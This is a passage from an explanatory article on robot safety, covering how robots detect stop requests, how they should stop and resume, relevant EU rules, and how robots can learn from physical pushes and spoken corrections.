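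In the first example, one missed stop is as bad as 99 false stops, so it is still worse than 58 of them. The detector would be worthwhile if, about once every two working days, it caught a request that the robot would otherwise have missed. But this assumes that the 58th false stop is no worse than the first. In practice, people may ignore a robot that keeps stopping for no reason, or turn the detector off. Each false stop then does more harm, so the threshold rises.

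Existing detectors can do worse than the example. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) used nearly 16 hours of recordings of 42 people talking to a social robot or a voice assistant. In one task, software had to detect when people interrupted to correct the robot. The organisers' model classified 97% of three-second windows correctly, but only about 3% of windows contained such an interruption, so software that never raised an alarm would have scored about the same.

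When the organisers simulated live use, the model caught 29% of the interruptions and raised 97 false alarms. The published scores imply that it caught 9 out of 31, with about eleven false alarms for each one caught. If the test sessions were of average length, there were about 30 false alarms an hour. Neighbouring windows overlap, so one misreading may cause several false alarms. The organisers had also adjusted the model after seeing its test results, so it could do worse on new data. Two teams later got better results.

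About 8% of this model's alarms were correct. That is too few for a conversation, where an unnecessary interruption may be as bad as a missed one and the threshold would be 50%. Near someone's hand, where the threshold is 1%, 8% would be enough to justify stopping. The model would be worth using there, but it wouldn't be safe to rely on because it would still miss most of the requests.

### Matching the response to the cue

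A robot can also slow down instead of stopping or carrying on as before. Suppose that slowing down unnecessarily is a tenth as bad as stopping unnecessarily, and that slowing down halves the harm of a missed stop. With the values from the first example, the robot should slow down once the probability that the person wants it to stop reaches about 0.2%, and stop completely only above about 1.8%. Adding this intermediate response makes the robot react earlier but stop less often.

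The evidence suggests a rough division:

| Cue | First response |
|---|---|
| Stop button or released enabling switch | Full stop |
| "Stop", unexpected contact, or a hand in the arm's path | Full stop |
| Open palm held towards the robot | Full stop, if tests show few false alarms |
| "No", or a request for a different result | Pause and ask, if nobody is in danger |
| Freezing, grimacing or a shocked expression | Slow down, then ask |
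| Smiling, laughing or talking to someone else | None on its own |

Spoken stop words and unexpected contact should be among the highest-priority stop cues because their meaning is usually clear and software can detect them without interpreting someone's mood. Facial reactions are less reliable, and the robot can usually slow down and then ask about them. If someone is within reach of the arm, the robot should stop before asking, whichever cue it detects.

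A grimace followed by "no" is stronger evidence than either cue alone, so the software can raise its estimate that the person wants the robot to stop. This needs care when something other than the robot could have caused both cues. If someone drops a tray nearby, for example, people may flinch and shout without objecting to the robot.

None of this can replace a physical stop device. A button works in a noisy room and in the dark, doesn't depend on a trained model or a network, and leaves no doubt about what the person wants. But people have to know where it is and be able to reach it, whereas a visitor holding a box in both hands can still shout.

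Suppose a person can't reach the button in 20% of emergencies but always shouts "stop", and the robot misses 8.5% of shouts. Luna's software missed its stop words at that rate. If these failures were independent, the button and the shout would both fail in 1.7% of emergencies. In reality, they would fail together more often, because someone who freezes will neither press a button nor shout. The robot therefore needs limits that apply without any signal, such as the lower speed near people that Kirschner and colleagues based on their startle study.

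## What should the robot do when it is told to stop?

A robot that has recognised a stop request can cut its power immediately, brake and then cut power, or brake and stay powered. Any of these can hurt someone. Without power, an arm may drop onto a hand, and a humanoid falls over. Somebody also has to decide when the robot may move again.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

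| Category | What the machine does | What the block-sorting arm would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to its motors at once | Lock or sag, depending on its brakes |
| 1 | Brakes under power, then cuts power | Come to rest, then lock or sag |
| 2 | Brakes under power and keeps the power on | Come to rest and hold the block in the air |

Category 0 is the easiest to make reliable because it needs no working software, but its effect depends on how the robot is built. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes an arm that froze when someone pressed its emergency stop. An arm that locks like this can keep a hand trapped against the bench. The arm in Oberlender and Erel's screw-sorting study collapsed when its motors lost power, and an arm that collapses can land on a hand.

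Standards also distinguish stops by what triggers them. A safeguard triggers a protective stop automatically, for example when someone breaks a light curtain's beam. An emergency stop depends on a person noticing the danger and reaching the button, so designers may use it only to supplement other protection. IEC 60204-1 allows only Categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

An emergency stop stays latched until someone resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to their light curtain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. An operator has to clear the beams and then confirm on a control panel that the robot may continue. Without this manual reset, the robot could start again while someone who had walked all the way through the curtain was standing beside it.

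### How far does the robot travel first?

A robot keeps moving while the person reacts, while its electronics process the signal and while it brakes. The total distance is:

d = v × (t_person + t_robot) + v² / 2a

Here, v is the robot's speed, t_person is the time the person takes to act, t_robot is the delay before braking begins, and a is the deceleration. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, the person takes 0.7 seconds, the electronics take 0.1 seconds and the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared:

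d = 1 × (0.7 + 0.1) + 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05 m

The robot travels 105 cm before it stops, and it covers 70 cm of that before the person has done anything. A light curtain removes that part, so the robot would stop within 35 cm of the point where the curtain detected someone. Brakes twice as strong would shorten the total by only about 12 cm, while halving the speed would reduce it to 46 cm.

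A reaction time of 0.7 seconds is also optimistic. Obaid and colleagues' participants needed 2.25 seconds on average to begin a gesture, and with that delay the robot would travel 2.6 metres. With the original delays and deceleration, a bench arm moving at only 0.25 metres per second would stop in about 22 cm, which is still far enough to reach a hand resting beside the next hole.

### A robot that falls when the power goes

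Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. A safety engineer told the newspaper that if one loses power, "it can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers said they knew of no humanoid that had seriously injured or killed anyone.

Ordinary machine safety is based on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless. Ding and colleagues at Siemens use the term "fail-passive gap" for cases where this assumption fails. They studied it with a Unitree G1 humanoid that carries a one-inch cube between two workstations in an area of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guards the open side. When someone breaks the beams or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a wireless message to the robot, and onboard software commands the robot's balance policy to bring it to a standstill. The safe state is therefore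 standing upright with the motors still working.

In a Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop, two monitored switches cut the power. Their estimated rate of dangerous failure is 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one in 79,000 years of continuous operation. In the humanoid, the wireless message and the balancing policy replace those switches, and nobody has established how often they fail. Engineers can use existing methods to assess the equipment that sends the stop command, but not the robot's response to it.

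A humanoid also has to keep its balance when it stops. Braking too sharply can tip it over, so the quickest stop isn't always the safest. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put that foot down before it can stand still. Unlike a machine at rest without power, which needs nothing more to stay safe, it must then keep balancing for as long as the stop lasts. A software fault during that time could still make it fall on the person who stopped it.

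Ding and colleagues report results for one kind of stop, triggered by the loss of communication with the safety controller. They interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and in all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging but weak evidence of safety, since a robot that fell in 22% of such stops would still have about a 5% chance of staying upright in all 12 trials. They leave a full measurement of stopping distance at different speeds to later work.

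Their estimate of the worst response time, about 1.1 seconds, is probably too low. It allows 39 milliseconds for the wireless message, but the system waits up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. Using that limit gives about 1.27 seconds, close to the slowest trial. The difference affects where the light curtain should go. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, gives the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard as:

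S = K × T + C

K is the speed of an approaching person, 1.6 metres per second for someone walking, and T is the total time the machine takes to stop. C allows for how far someone can reach through the beams before the curtain detects them. Without C, the minimum distance rises from about 1.8 to 2.0 metres with the longer time. If the robot can walk up to the open side of its area, the curtain must be placed at least that far outside that area, and further if the robot may be walking towards the person.

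It is also uncertain which category the stop belongs to. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to Category 1, but a robot that stays powered to keep its balance fits Category 2 better, and IEC 60204-1 doesn't accept Category 2 for an emergency stop. A humanoid could sit down or lean on a support before cutting its power, which would make the stop Category 1. This would take time, and the robot could fall while doing it.

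Manufacturers are trying other solutions. Neura Robotics makes an 80 kg humanoid that, according to its founder, tries to recover its balance after a fault and collapses onto itself if it can't. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robots on wheels, with the battery and electronics low in the base. A wheeled robot can't climb stairs or steps, but on a flat factory floor, wheels may be the simplest way to make a stop safe.

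The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard for robots that must actively balance, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an account by the supplier Novanta. The standard is at the committee draft stage, and the panel expects to publish it by mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, also lists it as a planned European standard.

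The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out household robots and robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. Families and visitors, who have the least training in how to stop a humanoid, will therefore have to rely on other standards. A second part will deal with how companies install the covered robots for particular jobs.

### Would people stop a robot sooner if restarting were easy?

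An emergency stop can interrupt a whole production line, and restarting it takes time. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people therefore tend to avoid the button and instead let the machine carry on or find a way to work around it.

Herrmann proposes a separate intervention control, which interrupts the automatic process for a limited time while the system stays active in the background. For example, a driver might pause automatic parking while small children walk past. The person can then resume the process immediately, or the system can resume it by itself.

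Herrmann gives no figures on how often people avoid an emergency stop, and his main example concerns a different problem. Some truck drivers willingly turn off their automatic braking because cars joining the motorway trigger it unnecessarily, but they sometimes forget to turn it back on. An intervention button would help them because the braking would resume by itself. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface, which makes the idea hard to test.

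Benford and colleagues recorded what happened when someone actually had to press the button. In their workshops, professional dancers improvised with robot arms while a colleague stood ready at each arm's emergency stop. On 6 February 2024, a dancer was sitting beside an arm during a test when somebody played back a movement recorded on a different arm. The video lasts 40 seconds:

| Time on the video | What happened |
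|---|---|
| 12 s | The button operator, her hand over the button, followed the arm as it moved lower |
| 20 s | The dancer drew in both arms and glanced at the operator, and the person at the computer stood up |
| 27 s | The arm changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs |
| 29 s | With the arm close to the dancer's thigh, the operator pressed the button and said "sorry" |

The operator pressed the button about two seconds after the arm turned towards the dancer and nine seconds after other people began to look worried. Even two seconds is nearly three times the reaction time in the worked example, although she had no other job at that moment. She may have needed that long to see that the movement was a mistake.

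She said afterwards that she had feared she hadn't pressed the button properly. She also worried about shutting down the robot while a dancer was "having a great time". In another improvisation that day, an arm touched a dancer's back. The person at the button tensed up but didn't press it, believing the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. Neither of them mentioned the trouble of restarting the robot. They hesitated because they didn't want to interrupt someone and weren't sure anything was wrong.

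The same workshops did provide some evidence that people avoid disruptive stops. A built-in limit froze the arms without warning if a dancer moved them too fast or too far, which ended the improvisation. The dancers found this frustrating and learned to move the arms more slowly. But they were avoiding an automatic stop rather than deciding whether to press a stop button, and moving slowly was also safer.

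People can fail to use a stop button even when they wouldn't have to restart the machine afterward. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. People walked past for more than 20 minutes, and a few tried to help, but nobody pressed the marked button beside them until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. The passers-by may not have noticed the button, or may have thought it wasn't their place to press it.

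Herrmann's explanation is therefore plausible for a worker who has to answer for lost production, but it doesn't account for the hesitation in these cases. Making the robot's work easier to resume could still be useful, because an unnecessary stop would be less disruptive and people would be justified in stopping the robot on weaker evidence. It might also reassure someone who, like the button operator, worries about spoiling another person's work.

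Easy resumption could also make a robot more dangerous, especially if it resumes by itself. Suppose someone pauses the block-sorting arm and reaches in to free a jammed block. If a timer then restarts the arm, it may hit their hand. The ban on automatic restarts is meant to prevent this, so a pause near people should last until somebody deliberately ends it.

A person in a hurry may press "resume" before finding out what went wrong, or a colleague may press it without knowing why the robot stopped. Designers can reduce this risk by placing the resume control where the user can see the whole workspace and by showing who paused the robot.

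A frightened person may also hit whichever control is nearer, so the intervention control should halt the robot as quickly as the emergency stop does. The two should differ only when somebody wants to continue. The robot still needs the emergency stop, because a pause that runs through its ordinary computer can fail along with that computer.

### A graded response

These considerations suggest giving the robot five responses and matching each to the cues that call for it:

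| Response | What the robot does | Cue | How normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Continues at half speed or less | Freezing, grimacing or a shocked expression | By itself, once the cue has passed |
| Hold | Brakes and stays still under power | "Stop", an open palm, a hand in the arm's path or unexpected contact | Someone tells it to continue |
| Yield to touch | Gives way when pushed, without sagging | A push or grip that continues after the robot has stopped | The person lets go and tells it to continue |
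| Retreat | Backs away slowly along a path it knows is clear | A request to move back | Someone tells it to continue |
| Power off | Reaches a stable position, then cuts power | The emergency stop or a released enabling switch | Someone resets the device, then starts the robot separately |

This proposal still needs testing as a whole. Its basic rule is that the robot may slow down or stop on its own but needs a person's permission to restart after a stop. It doesn't need permission to speed up again after slowing down, because it never stopped working. Slowing down also shows the person that the robot has noticed them. Benford and colleagues argue for something similar in robot arms that people guide by hand, which could resist increasingly as they near a limit instead of suddenly freezing.

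Yielding matters most when the robot has pinned someone. A rigid hold would keep the person trapped, and so would a power cut that locks the brakes. If the arm yields, the person can push it in whichever direction frees them. The robot should still brake first, in case the person grabbed it in alarm.

Retreating needs the most caution because it requires the robot to move, which someone who says "stop" hasn't asked for. Another person may also be standing behind the robot, out of its view. The robot should back away only when someone asks it to, or when its designers have shown that staying put is more dangerous.

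How a robot can safely stop also depends on what it is holding. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping an action midway can create new risks. A gripper that opens when it loses power would do no harm if it were holding a foam block over the table, but could scald someone if it were holding a cup of hot tea. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers decide on approved ways to exit each action, then withdraw the robot's permission at random moments and check that it exits in one of those ways.

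A humanoid needs its own version of each response. To hold, it has to keep its balance. If someone pushes it, its arms can yield while its legs keep it upright. When someone presses the emergency stop, it should stop walking immediately but cut its power only once it is sitting or supported. If it loses its balance before then, a controlled collapse like Neura's may be the least harmful option, provided nobody is underneath.

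### What does EU law require?

Two European laws deal with stopping a learning robot. One is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006. IBF Solutions reports that a correction moved the regulation's start date from 14 to 20 January 2027.

Like the older directive, the Machinery Regulation requires a control that brings a machine safely to a complete stop. Most machines also need an emergency stop, which must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The same rules on latching and restarting apply. If a machine stops without cutting power to its motors, it must monitor and maintain the standstill. The regulation thus allows a powered hold, and its requirement to avoid additional risks weighs against an emergency stop that makes a humanoid fall on someone. The regulation also requires that people be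 able to correct a machine with self-evolving behaviour at any time to keep it safe.

The other law, the AI Act, requires in Article 14 that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively during use. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". Perez observes that such requirements rarely specify who may stop the system or what counts as a safe state. Defining a safe state is most of the engineering problem for a humanoid.

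However, Article 14 will not apply directly to most robots. In July 2026, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act, leaving only a few of its provisions in force for AI that counts as high-risk because it is a machine or a safety component of one. Article 14 is not among those provisions. Software that recognises a shouted "stop" and halts a robot arm could be such a safety component. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standards, describes this change as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

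The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out, they have to reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act's high-risk rules, which include Article 14. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The current dates are:

| Date | What begins to apply |
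|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on stopping |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14, for AI that is high-risk because of a listed use, such as certain biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14, for AI in some other regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery |

A robot can fall under both laws if it also uses AI for one of the listed purposes. For most other robots, Article 14 is for now a guide to what the Commission may require. It gives manufacturers little help in deciding when a stopped robot may resume. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from several countries and found binding stop requirements in only seven, none of which fully explained when a system may start again.

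## How can a robot learn from a push or a spoken correction?

A robot arm that gives way when pushed is safer than a rigid one, but it doesn't learn anything just by giving way. Once the person lets go and tells it to continue, it may return to the path they objected to. To avoid that, the robot has to estimate why the person pushed it and change its plan for the rest of the task. A spoken correction such as "keep away from my tea" gives the reason directly, but software still has to turn it into something the robot can measure.

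### Following the hand

Admittance control makes an arm follow a person's hand. Sensors measure the force of the push, and software calculates how fast a light, easily moved object would travel under that force. The motors then move the arm at that speed. In the simplest version, the speed v is the force F divided by a resistance b that the designer chooses:

v = F / b

If b is 50 newton-seconds per metre, a push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, moves the gripper at 0.2 metres per second. When the person lets go, the force drops to zero and the arm stops. A smaller b makes the arm easier to guide, but an accidental bump also moves it further.

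*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the arm in the Yale study of when people correct a robot used admittance control.

In impedance control, software measures how far the arm is from its planned position and calculates a force to pull it back, as if a spring joined the arm to its path. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a steady push of 10 newtons holds the arm 10 cm off its path, and the arm springs back when released. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues call impedance control the most prevalent way of handling physical contact with people.

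One advantage of the spring is that the person can feel where the robot is trying to go. Losey and colleagues kept some resistance in their learning robot for this reason. Without it, people couldn't easily tell what the robot now planned to do or whether it needed another correction.

Both kinds of control change where the arm is, but neither changes what the robot is trying to achieve.

### From a push to a preference

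Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat a push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function. Their method gives the robot a list of features, which are measurable properties of a path, such as its length or its distance from a cup. The reward is a weighted sum:

R(path) = w₁ × f₁(path) + w₂ × f₂(path) + …

A positive weight means more of the feature is better, and a negative weight means less is better. The robot has the list of features, but only the person knows the right weights.

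A push acts on one point of the path at one moment, whereas the reward scores a whole path. The software therefore bends the planned path into one that the person might have preferred:

corrected path = planned path + μ A⁻¹ U

U is the force of the push at the moment it happens and zero at every other moment, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A links each point to its neighbours and keeps both ends fixed. Suppose the path has five points and a push shifts the middle one by 10 cm. If A penalises uneven shifts between neighbouring points, as in Losey and colleagues' version, the points on either side shift by 5 cm and the ends stay where they are. Without these links, only the middle point would move.

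The method also needs an assumption about people. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that someone is more likely to make a correction if it greatly improves the path by their own standards, and less likely if it takes a lot of effort. The software then looks for weights that make the corrected path score well above the planned one, without straying far from the old weights. For a single push, it maximises:

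w · (f_corrected − f_planned) − |w − w_old|² / 2α

The first term rewards weights that favour the corrected path, and the second penalises large changes. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the learning rule:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

The step size, α, sets how much the robot learns from one correction. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights. It repeats the update at every time step while the push lasts, so it learns more from a long push than from a quick nudge.

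Because the push changes the weights, it can affect parts of the task that the person never corrected. A robot that has learned to stay away from one cup will also stay away from a second cup further along. In simulation, Losey and colleagues compared a robot that learned in this way with one that only kept the bent path. The learning robot avoided a laptop by itself after four corrections, while the other needed more corrections and more effort.

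The rule treats successive pushes as separate evidence, but they may be parts of the same correction. For example, someone might lift the robot's arm and then pull it sideways to get it around an obstacle. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to learn from the whole sequence.

### An example with two features

Suppose somebody has put a cup of tea beside the block-sorting board, and the arm carries a red block straight over it. The robot has two features, the length of its path and its distance from the tea, both measured on a common scale. It prefers short paths and gives no weight to the tea. The person pushes the arm away from the cup, which makes the path slightly longer and much further from the tea. With a step size of 2, the update gives:

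| | Path length | Distance from the tea |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | −1.0 | 0 |
| Change in the feature | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| New weight, updating both | −0.96 | 0.60 |
| New weight, updating only the larger change | −1.0 | 0.60 |

The corrected path was 0.02 worse than the planned one under the old weights but is about 0.16 better under the new weights (−0.96 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.30), so the arm will now go around the cup.

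Updating both weights also teaches the robot that the person minds long paths a little less, when they probably had no opinion about path length and only wanted to protect the tea. The error is small here, but an awkward push can cause larger ones. Someone who pushes the robot's arm down towards the table may tilt the cup it is carrying, and the robot would then learn to tilt cups.

Losey and colleagues guard against this by updating only the feature that changed most, as in the last row of the table. They assume that people want to correct one thing at a time, although people can correct something else a moment later. The features must be on a common scale; otherwise the software would compare centimetres with degrees.

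One simulation used a clumsy human who tended to pull the robot's arm towards their own body. The robot that updated one feature at a time needed corrections in 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 for the robot that updated all features. The two robots behaved identically when the simulated human corrected perfectly.

### What happened when people pushed

Losey and colleagues report two user studies with a seven-jointed Kinova arm that carried a cup. In the first, ten people each used a learning robot and one that returned to its plan after every push. The robot began with one of three faults: it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table or passed over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the right path beforehand and asked them to make the robot follow it with as little pushing as possible.

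With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot came closer to the right path (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the learning robot understood them at 5.1 on average, and the ordinary robot at 1.7. Judging by their degrees of freedom, the tests of force and time seem to assume 120 independent attempts, although only ten people made them. The questionnaire results don't have this problem, and they also favor the learning robot.

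The ordinary robot was a weak comparison because it always returned to the wrong path when people let go. The study shows that learning from pushes is better than ignoring them, but not that pushing is better than other ways of correcting the robot, such as repeating the instruction. All ten participants also had technical backgrounds.

Learning did not make the robot easier to predict. Participants rated how easily they could anticipate its response at 4.7, compared with 4.9 for the ordinary robot, not a significant difference. One participant said that after a hard push, the learning robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". People who can't tell how a push will change the robot's behaviour may push too hard or too often.

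The second study compared the two updating rules with 12 people, 11 of whom had technical backgrounds. In one task, the robot carried the cup too high, so only one weight was wrong. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, the single-feature rule learned significantly better weights. In both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt less need to undo what the robot had learned.

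When only the height was wrong, the single-feature robot was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but significantly worse at learning the right height. Losey and colleagues call this surprising and don't settle on a cause. Some pushes may have tilted the cup more than they lowered it. If a push changes the tilt by 0.25 and the height by 0.20, the single-feature robot learns only about the tilt, even though the person meant to correct the height.

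The choice of rule had no significant effect on how hard or how long people pushed. Participants may have had a better opinion of the single-feature robot partly because the researchers told them which rule the robot was using and how it worked.

Designers could use the single-feature rule where pushes tend to have side effects, but they should first check how often the largest change is the intended one. They can ask people what they meant to correct and compare the answers with the recorded changes.

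### When the reason is not on the list

The robot's designers have to supply the list of features, and people will sometimes push for a reason that isn't on it. Suppose the person has also left a phone on the bench, and the robot has no feature for phones. They push the arm away from the phone and, without meaning to, a little closer to the tea. If the push changes the distance from the tea by −0.12, the update lowers that feature's weight from 0.60 to 0.36. The robot becomes less careful with the tea and learns nothing about the phone.

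*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) examined this problem for pushes, and *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) also covered demonstrations. Tracking uncertainty about the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the robot still assumes that one of its possible explanations is right.

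Their remedy is for the robot to estimate how well its features can explain the correction, which they call situational confidence, and to learn less when the explanation is poor. In a simplified form, the update becomes:

new weights = old weights + c × α × (change in features)

The confidence, c, runs from 0 to 1. With c at 0.1, the push away from the phone would lower the weight on the tea only from 0.60 to about 0.58. A hard push that barely changes any feature on the list is a likely sign of low confidence, since a person with one of the listed reasons could have made the same change with less effort.

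Low confidence should limit only what the robot learns. The arm must still move when the person pushes it, because they may have an urgent reason that the designers did not anticipate. For example, someone frightened might shove the arm away from their hand, but a robot without a feature for hands would interpret the shove as a correction about the tea or the length of the path. Software could reduce this risk by learning only from pushes that continue after the arm has braked.

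If the robot learns less from a push it can't explain, it protects the tea, but the arm will still pass over the phone next time. If such pushes keep occurring at the same place, the robot should ask what is wrong. It could also ask the person to teach it the missing feature by guiding the arm a few times from directly above the phone to a safe distance away.

The approach also requires a planner that scores paths using an explicit list of weights. A VLA, the kind of neural network that runs many current robots, has no such list to adjust, so engineers would have to add a separate planner or save the push as training data.

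### What the moment of stepping in adds

The learning rule uses the direction and force of a push but not its timing, which could also be informative. If somebody grabs the arm just as it turns away from the red hole, they probably want the block to go in that hole.

Wang and colleagues looked for this information in recordings of 120 people supervising the Yale arm as it put shapes into coloured holes. The recordings cover 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections, and the researchers analysed the first correction in each attempt.

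They began by asking what prompts people to step in. Many learning methods assume that people do so when the robot's behaviour becomes less rational, which in this task means that its path becomes less efficient. Wang and colleagues calculated one score for this and added six other features of the motion:

- how closely the arm's direction matched a smooth route to the right hole
- how far the arm was from that route
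- how directly it was heading for the hole
- how steadily it kept its direction
- how legible its motion was
- how far it still had to go

A neural network learned to estimate, for each moment, the probability that the person had already stepped in. One version received all seven features and the other received only the rationality score. Across 200 random splits of the data, the version with seven features was better at identifying when people had stepped in and at predicting how many attempts they would correct.

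People therefore seem to respond to more than inefficiency, but the study doesn't show which feature matters most. Removing any one feature made little difference to the predictions, and removing the distance to the hole often improved them. Wang and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to how the arm is moving than to how far it has left to go.

They also conclude that people's decisions depend on the robot's earlier movements as well as its current position. That is plausible, but comparing the two versions of the network doesn't test it, because both received the whole history of the movement. A test would need a third version that received only data from the current moment.

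The next question was whether timing could reveal which hole the person had in mind. When someone takes hold of the gripper, the robot can measure the gripper's position and the direction of the first pull. The network also estimates how likely a person would be to step in at that moment if a particular hole were the right one. Suppose the first pull favours the red hole over the blue one by 60% to 40%, and the timing is three times as likely if the red hole is right. Multiplying 0.6 by three gives odds of 1.8 to 0.4, so the probability of the red hole rises to 82%. The version in the study gave timing more weight than the pull (0.8 versus 0.2).

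For corrections in the first 90% of the path, timing and pull together identified the goal better than either did alone. When Wang and colleagues also included corrections from the last 10%, the combination did worse than pull alone. The gripper is usually close to the correct hole by that point, so its position already indicates the goal.

Most corrections in these recordings came late. A later analysis of the same data, described below, found 876 usable corrections in the first 90% of the path. If both analyses count corrections the same way, that is about a quarter of the total, so timing helped with only a minority of corrections.

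Timing added no information once the person had let go. People usually released the gripper very near the hole they wanted, so the release position was almost enough to identify it. Wang and colleagues expect that timing might still help in harder tasks, where the end of a correction is a weaker clue to the goal.

A robot could use an early estimate to start helping the person move the arm towards the likely hole while they are still pulling. If the estimate were wrong, the arm would pull against the person correcting it. Wang and colleagues worked only with recordings, so how this assistance feels to a person is still untested.

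### Learning from the seconds before a correction

A robot can also learn from what it was doing just before a correction, because the person had come to find that behaviour unacceptable. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use this behaviour by turning each of the 876 early corrections into a set of comparisons.

In some comparisons, the corrected path after the person stepped in should score higher than the path the robot had planned, either as a whole or at each of 30 matching points. Other comparisons cover the time before the person stepped in. In one version, each moment should score lower than the one before it, on the assumption that the person grew steadily less satisfied until they took hold of the arm. In another, the score rises to a peak and then falls.

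A neural network learns a score, V, that fits these comparisons. The larger V(a) − V(b) is, the higher the predicted probability that the person prefers a to b. The method assumes only that the correction was better than what it replaced, not that it was ideal.

The researchers tested the scores in two ways. One test was to infer the right hole, with an error measure called KL divergence that is zero for a perfect estimate. The other was to predict how soon the person would step in. In the trials they used to choose between models, the average errors were:

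| Comparisons used for training | Error in inferring the hole | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole path | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| After: point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Before: steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before: rise, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The corrected path showed what people wanted better than the run-up to the correction did, but the run-up better predicted when they would act. A model that kept a separate score for each did well at both. It also worked for people whose corrections were not in the training data, which matters for a robot that interacts with visitors. It outperformed an adapted version of Korkmaz and Bıyık's MILE, but this isn't a direct test of the original because the adaptation learns scores rather than a policy.

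Simple weighted sums did much worse than the neural network. With point-by-point comparisons, a weighted sum had an error of 1.57 in inferring the hole, compared with 0.07 for the network. This suggests that a weighted sum can be too simple to capture how people judge a robot's movements. It doesn't refute the weight update, because the features were properties of the motion relative to a hole, not preferences about tea or tilt.

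The test was easier than real use, although an error of 0.94 seconds seems small enough for a robot to slow down before anyone touches it. The software already had the location of the right hole when it made its predictions, and a robot with that information would seldom need correcting. Every attempt also ended in a correction. In real use, the robot would first have to predict whether a correction was coming, and a false prediction would make it hesitate for no reason.

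Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the scores to control a robot, so it is still unknown whether a robot trained this way would need fewer corrections.

### Telling the robot why

A push shows the robot where to go, and words can explain why. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features. FLEX scores paths with the same kind of weighted sum as the push method, and it addresses cases where the reason for a correction is missing from the list.

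Suppose a robot is carrying coffee over a laptop and the person objects, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX makes up to three kinds of edit, in this order:

| Edit | What the language model does | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Writes code for a feature that the list lacks | Distance from the laptop |
| Generalise | Widens a feature to cover similar objects | Distance from all electronic devices |
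| Mask | Removes features that seem irrelevant | The robot ignores a wooden bowl |

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. Words thus determine what matters, and demonstrations determine how much.

The researchers first tested the edits in seven simulated navigation problems, scoring the resulting paths from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). FLEX averaged between 0.91 and 1.00 in every problem. A method that could only add features fell as low as 0.59, and one that began with a long list and could only remove features fell to 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once gave erratic results, from 0.64 to 0.99.

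Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, then used FLEX and the two single-edit methods. For each method, they went through five stages in which the objects on the table changed. At each stage, they saw the path of a simulated arm beside the path it should have taken and typed a correction in their own words.

Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than the method that only adds features on task performance (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047). Compared with the method that only removes features, FLEX scored significantly higher only on understanding intent (p = 0.031). FLEX also had the highest ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences were not significant.

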